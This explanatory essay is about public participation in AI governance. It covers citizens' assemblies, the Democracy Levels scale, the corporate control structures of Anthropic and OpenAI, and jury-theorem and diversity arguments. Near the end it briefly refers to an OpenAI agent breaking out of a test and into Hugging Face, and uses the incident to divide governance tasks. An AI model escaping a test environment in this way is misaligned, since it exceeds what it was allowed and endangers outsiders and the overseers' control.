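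Even the organisations struggled to be heard. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions complain that there were few opportunities to engage directly with governments and that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented. They ask the UN to help people from poorer countries get visas, and to tell speakers of any change to their panel at least two weeks ahead. A community assembly without these groups' professional staff would find it even harder to get a speaking slot.

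It is also unclear how much influence a slot would bring. In *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, the Global Network Initiative sees a "glaring lack of clarity" about the Dialogue's purpose. The Dialogue's summaries help set the terms for talks between governments ahead of a review of the UN's Global Digital Compact at the end of 2027, but the Dialogue does not write rules. An assembly's recommendation would therefore have to survive the co-chairs' summary, the talks and the review, and then a national government would have to act on it.

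At the end of July, the Citizens' Track on AI campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, which it describes as practical steps to support a citizens' track. That Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the aim is for hundreds of community assemblies to feed into it. In September the campaign held workshops to design a toolkit to help communities run these assemblies. In November the new co-chairs were still planning the months ahead, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), so the agenda was probably still open.

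Money is the more immediate obstacle. Connected by Data (2026) acknowledged in late July that the next steps had no dedicated budget. If 200 assemblies each paid 40 members the $500 that Snohomish County offered, the payments alone would cost $4 million. Unpaid assemblies would be far cheaper but probably less representative. The answers from many small assemblies can also be combined only if they discuss comparable questions. A toolkit that ensures this leaves each community less freedom to choose its own subject.

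### What surveys show

Surveys are much cheaper than assemblies and reach more people, and they clearly show public support for regulating AI. Davies cites a 2025 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 70 percent of people across 42 countries regarded AI regulation as necessary, with a majority in every country. In Britain, a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the share who wanted AI legislation rose from 62 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. Davies notes that Parliament passed no such legislation in that time. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that popular demand for regulation has also surged in the United States.

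Davies doesn't give the wording of these questions or the number of people who answered them. The wording matters a great deal when a question asks about "regulation", because one respondent may be thinking of labels on fake videos and another of a licence for every large model. Suppose 70 out of 100 people say that regulation is necessary (as in the KPMG survey), but 30 of them want only labels, 25 want only licences and 15 want only a ban on certain uses. A large majority then supports regulation, but no particular law has majority support. Frazier therefore thinks polls can give only a broad indication of how the public would view different proposals.

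The Taiwanese results suggest that support for a specific measure can also shift once people discuss it. Before the discussion, disclosing algorithms (83.1 percent) was about as popular as having citizens oversee fact-checking (83.7 percent). Afterwards they were 24 points apart, and a minister could not have predicted from the first answers which of the two would lose support.

People's distrust of AI companies may be a better guide for politicians than their views on particular rules, because people can judge that a company has an interest in selling its product without understanding algorithms. Few of the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted the companies to make decisions about AI. But people who distrust the companies don't necessarily trust whoever would replace them. Someone who wants OpenAI to have less power may not want a government agency to have it instead.

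### Voting on AI

Election winners can pass laws, unlike the assemblies and panels described so far. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and take control in January 2027. AI was a newly prominent issue. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

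AI does not seem to have decided many votes, however. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI probably made no difference outside some local races and ballot measures. Most people who voted for a Democrat presumably did so for other reasons, but their votes still affect AI policy. A ballot measure on a data centre settles a single question, whereas a congressional election gives the winner power over everything from taxes to model testing, with very little instruction from voters about either.

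Politicians can still respond to an issue that did not decide their election if they think it might decide the next one. Transformer found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and that groups favouring stricter safety rules did well. This may make legislators less afraid of the industry's money. The results are weaker evidence of what voters want, since such groups may back candidates who were going to win anyway.

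Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. These don't need the president's approval, so committees could soon require AI companies to answer questions under oath even if no bill becomes law.

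## How much power has the public been given, and who should grant it?

Voters in Monterey Park could ban data centres from their city, whereas Meta and OpenAI could choose whether to act on what people said in their consultations. The Democracy Levels in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grade such cases by how much decision-making power has passed from a single authority, such as a company or a regulator, to a democratic process.

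### The six levels

The scale takes its inspiration from self-driving cars, which engineers grade by how much of the driving has passed from the person to the software. Ovadya and colleagues illustrate it with rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people. If the authority is a company, the levels work like this:

- L0: The company writes the rules by itself.
- L1: The company asks a democratic process for recommendations, when it likes and on a question it chooses, and interprets them as it sees fit.
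- L2: The process produces finished rules. They take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure, or on grounds, that it fixed in advance.
- L3: The rules are binding, and the company can set them aside only if a procedure agreed beforehand finds them infeasible.
- L4: The company also commits to starting a binding process whenever a certain condition arises, such as the planned deployment of a new model. It can no longer avoid a decision by never asking.
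- L5: Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when to hold such processes and how to run them.

At L2, unlike L1, the public's decision takes effect if the company does nothing. Suppose an assembly concludes that a chatbot must never try to change how a user votes. At L1, the company can drop the rule by ignoring it, whereas at L2 it has to go through the veto procedure to block the rule.

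Each grade applies to one kind of decision. A company could be at L2 for model releases and L4 for its model specification, and could agree to be bound for only two years.

### Why more power can make things worse

The levels measure only power. Ovadya and colleagues judge the quality of a process separately, using questions such as whether participants were representative and well informed, whether organised groups could manipulate the result, and whether anyone could carry out the decision. They also ask whether the authority can bind itself and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. If the process is poor, a higher level is risky because it binds the authority to a badly made decision.

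Suppose a company lets anyone with a link vote on the rules for how its chatbot may persuade people, and 1,500 ordinary users take part. A political consultancy then sends in 2,000 supporters, who vote to let the chatbot tailor campaign messages to each voter. At L1, the company's staff can disregard the result if they notice the odd voting pattern, but at L3 they have to train the model to follow the rule.

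The same thing can happen without cheating. If OpenAI had promised to adopt the results of its 2025 study, it might have had to allow more tailored political content, which the participants might have opposed after a proper discussion.

Ovadya and colleagues leave open which decisions should be democratic. But they think the moral case for a democratic process is stronger when a decision burdens outsiders, when they can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. One of their examples is deciding what safety threshold a model must meet before release. Companies have instead mostly consulted people about how chatbots should behave.

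### Grades for the main cases

Ovadya and colleagues graded only a few company efforts. The other grades below are based on their definitions, and a reader could reasonably dispute some of these grades. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel made up mostly of lawyers, former policymakers and civil society figures, reviews the company's decisions about what people may post.

| Case | Level | Reason | Whose grade |
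|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | L0 moving to L1 | The public's principles informed a research model, and one clause reached a released model | Ovadya and colleagues |
| Meta's Community Forums on AI | L1 | They only inform Meta's policies and products | Ovadya and colleagues |
| Meta's Oversight Board, on single posts | L4 | It regularly makes decisions that bind Meta | Ovadya and colleagues |
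| Meta's Oversight Board, on general policy | L1 | Its opinions are not binding | Ovadya and colleagues |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study (2025) | L1 | OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to adopt | Estimate |
| Claude's constitution (2026) | L0 | Anthropic decided, with advice from reviewers it picked | Estimate |
| Taiwan's deliberation (2024) | L1 | The ministry had no duty to adopt the results | Estimate |
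| Belgium's panel (2024) | L1, but L0 for the AI Act | A government asked for advice but received it after the Act's final approval | Estimate |
| Swiss assembly (2025) | L0 | No authority had agreed to consider its proposals | Estimate |
| Snohomish County's assembly (2026) | L1 | The council had to respond but could reject everything | Estimate |
| Monterey Park's data-centre ban (2026) | L3 | The vote was binding, and only another vote can lift the ban | Estimate |

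No company in the table has let a representative group of the public make a binding decision about an AI model. The Oversight Board has the highest grade, L4, but Ovadya and colleagues point out that it was not designed to represent the public. It limits Meta's power without giving that power to users.

Anthropic would not have had to do much more to reach L2 in 2023. According to Ovadya and colleagues, it could have done so by setting rules in advance for merging, rewording, and accepting or rejecting the public's statements. Snohomish County's council could have reached L2 by agreeing to adopt each recommendation unless it was illegal or cost more than a stated sum.

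A level describes what people are entitled to, which can differ from how much influence they have. Britain's dialogue on AI in schools would also get L1, yet its organisers say it changed government standards. Conversely, binding votes can fail if hardly anyone takes part. Facebook (now Meta) once let its users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because of low turnout (Frazier, 2026, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*).

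### Who can overrule the companies' managers?

Members of the public have been able to own part of Anthropic since its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, but they get almost no control over it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a holding company owned by the seven founders has a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The ordinary shares together have the other 49.9 percent, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. If no majority of the founders agrees, their share follows the split among the ordinary votes. The special share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

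The main exception is the board. Another special share lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are designed to ensure that the five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The four now in office are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist.

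These trustees may restrain the founders, but nobody outside the company and the trust chooses them. The blogger loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that trustees elect their successors and that the trust agreement is not public. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

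The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI and can appoint and remove all the company's directors. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, adds that the Foundation's right to remove them is not exclusive. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

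The committee's independence is open to question because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. Neither does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, though he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The *OpenAI Report Card* says his appointment met a legal requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

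OpenAI's history suggests that a formal power may be hard to use. Its board had the authority to fire Sam Altman and did so on November 17, 2023. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. Still, a committee that wanted to stop a profitable release could face the same pressure. A citizens' assembly with a binding vote might face it too, with less knowledge of the company and no staff.

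Neither company is above L0 on control if the measure is power held by a democratic process. But the public did have some indirect influence on OpenAI through California's attorney general, an elected official who set conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. The committee's power to halt releases is written into an agreement with the attorney general.

### Does consultation give companies legitimacy they have not earned?

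A company may get credit for consulting people even if it keeps the decision for itself. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* describes the usual processes as superficial at best and warns that they can create an appearance of equality without meaningful change. Frazier calls this danger "participation washing". In *What’s Democratic About ‘Democratizing AI’?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues make a similar charge against Meta, which spoke of "democratizing AI" when it gave researchers one of its language models.

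Empty consultation is worrying partly because people don't always see through it. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) reviews studies in which people were more satisfied with a result when they thought the process was fair, whether or not the result favoured them. A company could exploit this by consulting people and then changing nothing.

One experiment that Wielinga and Buijsman describe suggests that people also value real power. Participants used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. They found the division fairer when they could discuss and change it, even though 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman think people valued being heard, but they acknowledge that the participants may have found that no better division was available. Either way, the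 participants could have changed the result, which people in an L1 consultation can't do.

Ovadya and colleagues answer the charge of empty participation by arguing that organisations have to build "democratic muscle" and that taking on too much at once can backfire. A company that has never run an assembly does not know how to brief the assembly's members, turn their conclusions into training material or legally bind itself to the result. They would therefore compare each company with its own past and with its competitors instead of with an ideal. Their scale also makes it easier to notice when a company claims to be more democratic than it is.

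This is a reasonable defence of a first experiment, but it becomes weaker each time a company repeats the experiment at the same level. Meta has held forums since 2022 and is still at L1. Anthropic went from an L1 experiment in 2023 to a constitution written at L0 in 2026. The outside organisations that run these processes have probably become better at it, but the companies have not used this added capacity to give up any power. A company that wants people to believe this defence could take the small step of stating, before its next consultation, the grounds on which it may reject the result.

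### Himmelreich's case for using existing institutions

Some critics think that more participation is the wrong goal even if companies are sincere. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections:

1. The demand rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a genuine need for legitimacy.
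2. It duplicates existing ways of governing.
3. Participation uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
4. It is morally short-sighted, so the public overlooks some problems and creates others.
5. It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

An invented case illustrates the last objection. If a government algorithm wrongly stops a woman's disability payments, she needs a quick appeal and her money back. A seat in an assembly on algorithms would take up several of her weekends and might help nobody until the following year. Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead. In Britain, for example, this could mean giving a regulator the power to stop a dangerous release and making the regulator answer to Parliament.

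Wielinga and Buijsman answer the first objection by arguing that developers must listen to the people whose lives an AI system affects in order to treat them as equals, whether or not this improves the system. They also insist that decision-makers take people seriously, so their argument counts against consultations that nobody intends to act on. But it does not show that every affected person needs a new forum, since a human official who hears the disabled woman's appeal fairly might also treat her as an equal.

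The second objection is harder to answer. OpenAI's agreement with California came from an existing office using existing law, and it set out a power to halt releases that no citizens' assembly has had. Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial but argue that it is insufficient, because companies know more about their models and can act faster, and because AI crosses borders. They add that politicians may want to concentrate power in their own hands. Many people also don't want a ministry to decide how a chatbot discusses abortion.

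In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) discuss eight sceptical arguments that they regard as misconceptions, but they allow that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. Himmelreich's objection about resources could be one of them. Two hundred assemblies a year on small questions would take time and money that participants and governments could have used for other things. This is a good reason to save deliberation for decisions that affect many people who cannot opt out.

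### Lafont's objection to powerful assemblies

Critics of empty participation want citizens' assemblies to have more power. But the political philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that giving such bodies the power to decide would reduce the democratic legitimacy of the whole political system.

Suppose 100 people chosen by lot spend a month studying whether AI companies may publish the weights of their strongest models, and their decision is binding. The other citizens did not elect the members and can't vote them out, and most haven't heard the evidence that changed the members' minds. They have to obey without having had a chance to be persuaded, which Lafont calls blind deference. According to a review of her book, she regards both binding assemblies and rule by experts as shortcuts, and thinks better results require citizens to go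 down the "long, participatory road" together. She still sees a use for assemblies that help the public deliberate instead of deciding for it.

One answer is to give an assembly only part of the power. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), which defends government by lottery, proposes pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one. The public could then examine a bill when it reached the elected chamber, and voters could punish the politicians who passed it. This deals with much of the problem, but it also lets elected politicians block whatever the assembly wants.

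Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, doubt that an assembly can do much to stimulate debate in a polarised society. They suggest that some citizens could reasonably trust its recommendation without following all the reasons for it. People already do this with a doctor's advice. Trusting an assembly of strangers is easier to justify if it was representative, heard both sides and had no stake in the answer.

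Lafont's objection has much less force against assemblies at L1, because an elected body still decides. It applies at L3 and above, the levels that critics of empty participation want. A binding referendum after an assembly could satisfy both Lafont and these critics, since the whole public would decide, informed by the assembly's findings. But it would be impractical to hold a referendum on every change to a chatbot's rules.

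### Who should start a new process?

In 2023, Altman asked Congress for a new agency to regulate AI. Fortune (2023), in an article favouring citizens chosen by lot, pointed out that neither he nor the psychologist Gary Marcus, who testified with him, mentioned the public. Landemore now thinks the heads of AI companies may be best placed to organise a global deliberation. She grants that a document based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but notes that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions.

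The comparison is encouraging about whether an imperfect start can be corrected, but less so about who would correct it. American women won a constitutional right to vote in 1920, more than 130 years after the Constitution took effect, through political institutions they could petition and pressure. Landemore may be right that AI companies can start soonest, but they can also stop whenever they like, and someone left out of one company deliberation has no comparable way to demand a place in the next.

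A company could bind itself more firmly to public input. Anthropic's trust shows that corporate law allows founders to give outsiders lasting power over their company. In principle, a similar share could let a citizens' assembly elect a director or veto changes to Claude's constitution. No such arrangement exists, and shareholders might resist it, but it would be much harder to withdraw than a promise to listen to the public.

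### The People's AI Constitution Council

Frazier proposes that the government create a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans chosen by lottery. Members would receive three months of training about AI and then serve two-year terms. The council would select three model constitutions, and AI companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of them.

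AI companies, research organisations and universities could submit candidate constitutions, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The Council would not write any itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, would analyse them and evaluate how models trained on them behaved. The selected constitutions would remain in force for two years unless new capabilities made one inadequate. In that case, CAISI could convene the Council and suggest amendments. The next Council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions.

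The Council would reach about L4 on the Democracy Levels over a narrow area. Its choices would bind the government as a buyer, and a new Council would revisit them on a fixed schedule. The Council would fall short of L5 because it would not control its own rules. It would have no binding power over models sold to other customers. Companies could ignore it by giving up government contracts, and those that complied could still sell different models elsewhere. Frazier expects few companies to give up such lucrative work, and thinks large firms and nonprofits would come to prefer models that met the federal standard.

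This indirect influence may be small. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that Anthropic's current constitution does not cover some models built for specialised uses, and says these include those the company supplies to the Defense Department. A company could similarly train a separate version for the government and leave its consumer product unchanged.

Offering three constitutions also weakens the Council. Each company would choose the one that suited it best, so the least demanding of the three would set the standard. Frazier does not specify a voting rule, but a proportional one might guarantee any 34 members a constitution they agreed on. They could pick a lax text that every company then adopted, against the wishes of the other 66 members. Choosing one constitution by majority would avoid this, but every federal model would then follow the same text.

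The companies might also write all three. Their staff have the most experience drafting constitutions, and the signature requirement would do little to stop them from entering more through friendly groups. OpenAI could reach 100,000 signatures if one in 12,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users signed. The Council might approve documents that the companies already had, which the companies could then describe as the people's choice.

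Government could capture the Council as well. CAISI would judge the candidates, decide when to suggest changes, and probably play a central role in preparing the members' training. Lawfare expects regulators to target model constitutions because constitutions are effective at shaping what models do. An administration that wanted chatbots to favour its views could pressure CAISI without interfering with the lottery. If private buyers followed the federal standard, as Frazier hopes, that pressure would also affect the models they buy.

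Recruitment would be difficult because few people accept invitations even to much shorter assemblies, and fewer could leave a job or a family business for two years. A good salary and a right to return to work would help. Without them, the Council could be balanced by age, sex and region and still consist mostly of people with unusually flexible lives.

Even a well-run Council would control only the text that guides a model's behaviour, not whether a company may build a more dangerous model or publish its weights. Its survival would depend on who created it. If a president set up the Council by changing purchasing rules, the next president could probably abolish it the same way. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, but Frazier proposes the Council partly because so many Americans distrust Congress.

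## Do larger and more varied groups make better decisions about AI?

Legitimacy is a reason to involve the public in decisions about AI, but it isn't evidence that public input improves those decisions. A council of 100 Americans chosen by lottery might have the right to select constitutions for AI models and still choose worse ones than a dozen specialists would. People who think public input improves decisions often rely on two mathematical arguments, one about voting and one about solving problems together.

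### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. He also assumed that voters' errors are independent, so one voter being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to reach the right majority decision (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

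Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.6. In a group of three, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 percent of the time.

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 25% | 2% |

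If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This matters for technical questions about AI, such as whether a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. If most people judged that by how politely the chatbot declines, a majority vote of a million people would almost certainly give the wrong answer.

### When everybody makes the same mistake

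A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes are still correlated if the voters saw the same evidence or learned to think about the subject in the same way.

Suppose all the members of an assembly read the same briefing about a model's dangers. In 80 percent of cases the briefing is sound, and each member is right with probability 0.7. In the other 20 percent it is misleading, and the probability drops to 0.2. Each member's overall chance of being right is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. But a majority of 101 members is right only about 80 percent of the time, because it is almost always right when the briefing is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. If the members' errors were independent, the majority would be right 98 percent of the time.

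A majority of 11 falls only from 75 percent to 74, but even a million members would do no better than 80 percent. Once an assembly has 100 members, improving the briefing would therefore help much more than adding members. If the briefing were sound 90 percent of the time, the ceiling would rise to 90 percent.

AI models could become a shared source of error. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any country surveyed. If many voters ask the same few chatbots for advice, their mistakes will be correlated even if they never meet. Voters may not notice that their advice comes from the same sources. Enríquez and colleagues describe "correlation neglect", in which people treat repeated information as independent confirmation and become overconfident.

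### Adding people who know less

Condorcet's assumption that everyone is equally competent is also unrealistic. If three specialists are each right with probability 0.8, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If eight people who are each right with probability 0.6 join them, the majority of the 11 is right only about 86 percent of the time. Adding 98 such people instead of eight raises the figure above 98 percent, but only if their errors are independent. If they all relied on the same briefing, they might make the same mistakes, and the three specialists might do better alone.

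One reply is that nobody can reliably tell who the competent people are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some citizens judge better than others, but argues that those left out could reasonably object to being ruled by people whose competence isn't established beyond reasonable doubt. This reply has some force for AI because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them.

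The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before the vote. The question of whether a model can find flaws in banking software has one. It is much less clear that the question of how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research does. Ambiguous questions make this worse, because members may answer different questions. If organisers ask whether a company should release a model, some members may vote on whether it is safe and others on whether people want it. Condorcet's argument therefore applies best to factual questions, though ordinary people may know too little to answer them well. It applies least clearly to questions of value, where the public has the strongest claim to a say.

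### Varied problem-solvers

Condorcet's voters choose between two options, but someone has to come up with those options first. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, studied how groups search for a good solution among many. They define diversity as differences in how people represent a problem and look for answers, which may or may not accompany differences in age, sex or ethnicity.

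*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how variety can help. Four possible solutions are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Three problem-solvers, here called Ana, Ben and Cara, each start from a solution and either improve it or get stuck.

| Starting solution | Ana ends at | Ben ends at | Cara ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
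| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

Ana is the best individual, but a second person who thinks exactly like her would add nothing, because both would get stuck at 50. Ben and Cara together do better than two Anas, with an average of 81.25. Starting from 25, Cara gets to 50 and Ben then gets from 50 to 75. Ana and Ben together always reach 100.

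Hong and Page ran a larger version on a computer. They placed 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver was a short program with three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11, which set how many places ahead it looked. It moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when none of its three steps led to one. The next program then took over from that point, and this continued until no program in the group could find a higher value.

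With numbers up to 12, the ten best programs averaged 92.56 as a group over 50 trials, while ten chosen at random averaged 94.53. The gap was larger with numbers up to 20 (93.52 against 96.08) and smaller in groups of twenty. The best programs tended to be similar, so they got stuck in the same places.

They also proved that a randomly drawn group will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals from a bigger random draw, for some sufficiently large sizes of group and draw. Their theorem assumes that no problem-solver always finds the best solution, that somebody can improve on any solution short of the best, and that one problem-solver is better on average than all the others.

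### From varied groups to democracy

Landemore used this result to argue for democracy. According to *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016), a critique of her book *Democratic Reason*, she holds that a democratic procedure is likely to decide better than a council of experts or a benevolent dictator. In the book, she argues that including more people probably brings in more ways of thinking. If so, organisers can include a lot of people, or choose some by lot, without having to identify whose way of thinking will help.

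The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. It also needs to assume that no two solutions have the same value. The conclusion then almost restates the premises, which already imply that the whole pool working together always succeeds and the best individual sometimes fails.

She illustrates the trick with a die. Suppose there are six problem-solvers, one for each face, and number 1 is the best. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand rolls will include number 1 well over fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of number 1, who together do no better than one copy. An employer can't hire fifty copies of an applicant, so the theorem can't be used to decide whom to hire.

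Thompson reproduced the computer result but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity. She built groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* replies that Thompson's criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but accepts that her point about randomness is valuable. Singer (2018), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the original explanation and says that the dispute depends on how one measures diversity. Singer has a point, because Hong and Page's measure treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although both programs look the same distances ahead. Ten programs could get the highest possible score using only ten different numbers, while ten random programs with numbers up to 20 would use about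 16 on average. Thompson's experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a more useful kind of variety explains the result.

Romaniega's objections to the political use of the theorem are harder to answer. All the problem-solvers in the model agree on how good each solution is, whereas people who argue about AI often disagree about this. The model also implies, contrary to the experience of every parliament, that a large enough random group will always agree unanimously on the correct answer.

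### Where the model favours experts

Landemore and Sakai defend Hong and Page's theorem against the charge that it is trivial in their conference draft *Revisiting Plato's Cave* (2024). They point out that every theorem's conclusion is contained in its premises, and that this one still surprises people who trust experts. But they accept that a single model can't support a general claim about politics. They searched 2,662 works that cited Hong and Page and found ten close replications or mathematical analyses.

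In the replications, random groups generally beat the best individuals when problems were very unpredictable, meaning that the value of one solution didn't help predict the value of similar ones. As problems became more predictable, the random groups' advantage shrank or the experts did better. The best mix of members also depended on how the group worked. A group of mostly experts with one or two others did best on predictable problems when members took turns, but a roughly equal mix did best when everyone searched at once and adopted the best result.

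They conclude that ordinary citizens should lead on the most uncertain political questions and that experts should gain influence as questions become more predictable. This is a big concession from Landemore, but the conclusion may still be too strong. In the model's very unpredictable case, nobody understands the problem at all. Few decisions about AI are like that, since engineers know, for example, that an agent with access to passwords is more dangerous than one without.

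Landemore and Sakai also acknowledge that nobody has formally proved the step from varied groups to large ones. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) are more sceptical in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They think variety may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

One paper in the review found that the theorem doesn't apply to choices between two options, such as whether to release a model. With only two options, anyone who can improve on the worse one has found the better one, so the problem isn't too difficult for one person. The theorem may be a reason to consult a varied group while an organisation is still looking for options, such as different safeguards or a staged release, but it isn't a reason to let that group make the final choice.

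### Does deliberation improve judgement?

How well people judge is an assumption in the models, so experiments are needed to measure it. Enríquez and colleagues summarise studies in which participants in deliberative forums learned facts about policy, took more moderate positions and became less hostile to their opponents. The gains in knowledge can be modest. In Taiwan's online deliberation, the average number of questions participants answered correctly rose by only 0.5.

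An average gain in knowledge can also hide differences in who learned. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, by Ársælsson and Gastil, tests whether knowledge gains differed between people with different identities, using thirteen experiments on the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which randomly selected voters study a ballot measure and write a short statement for other voters. Such differences would matter for a ballot measure on AI if the issue became partisan, because a statement that informed only one party's voters could raise average knowledge while leaving the other party's voters as misinformed as before.

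*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compared 22 minipublics, groups of citizens brought together to deliberate, and found that participants' reasoning improved significantly where organisers began with group activities and allowed plenty of time. Meeting doesn't automatically improve people's reasoning, so a weekend of presentations about AI may achieve less than its organisers hope.

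In the Habermas Machine experiments, just reading each other's opinions did not make groups less divided. Even when views do change, it can be hard to tell whether they improved. People in the study by Anthis and colleagues changed their preferred budgets after debating AI agents, but nobody could check whether the new budgets were better, because there was no correct budget.

In *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, Gastil (2018) argues that no realistic experiment can capture deliberation in its full complexity. But researchers could test factual judgement more directly by asking people to predict outcomes that can be checked later, such as whether attackers will exploit a particular software flaw within six months. They could randomly assign some people to read a briefing and discuss it, some to read the same briefing alone and some to do neither. Comparing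 the first two groups would separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the briefing.

### Which safety outcomes have researchers measured?

Researchers have done little to measure how public input affects AI safety. The clearest result is that the model Anthropic trained on the public's rules showed less social bias, though its harmlessness scores were ambiguous.

The published accounts of the exercises by Anthropic, OpenAI and Taiwan's government do not report whether public input made a model less useful to someone planning a biological attack or less likely to escape human control. They also do not report whether it reduced accidents or fraud losses, or led to a better decision about releasing a model. There may be such benefits that nobody has looked for. With Anthropic's method, a company could easily check for some of them by training two models that differ only in who wrote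 their rules and running its usual tests for dangerous abilities on both.

### Which decisions suit an assembly?

The evidence does not support leaving every decision about AI to the public, or every one to specialists. According to a 2026 argument, the work divides into four tasks, and citizens' assemblies suit the first and last. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face raises a question of each kind.

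| Task | Question about the break-in | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting values and acceptable risk | How much danger to outsiders is worth accepting to test a model's hacking ability? | An assembly, advised by specialists |
| Technical diagnosis | How did the agent get out of the test? | Specialists |
| Emergency response | Should the company switch off all its agents tonight? | Officials or company staff, within bounds an assembly helped set |
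| Later review | Did the people in charge act as they should have? | An assembly, using the specialists' findings |

DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* says that experts can identify what is possible, while the public can work out through deliberation what is desirable. Specialists might estimate that one model would cause about ten deaths a year through bad medical advice, and that another has a one in 100,000 chance each year of helping to kill a million people. Both average ten deaths a year (1,000,000 / 100,000 = 10), but many people would consider the second model much worse. Technical knowledge can't settle whether they are right, but an assembly has time to consider the question.

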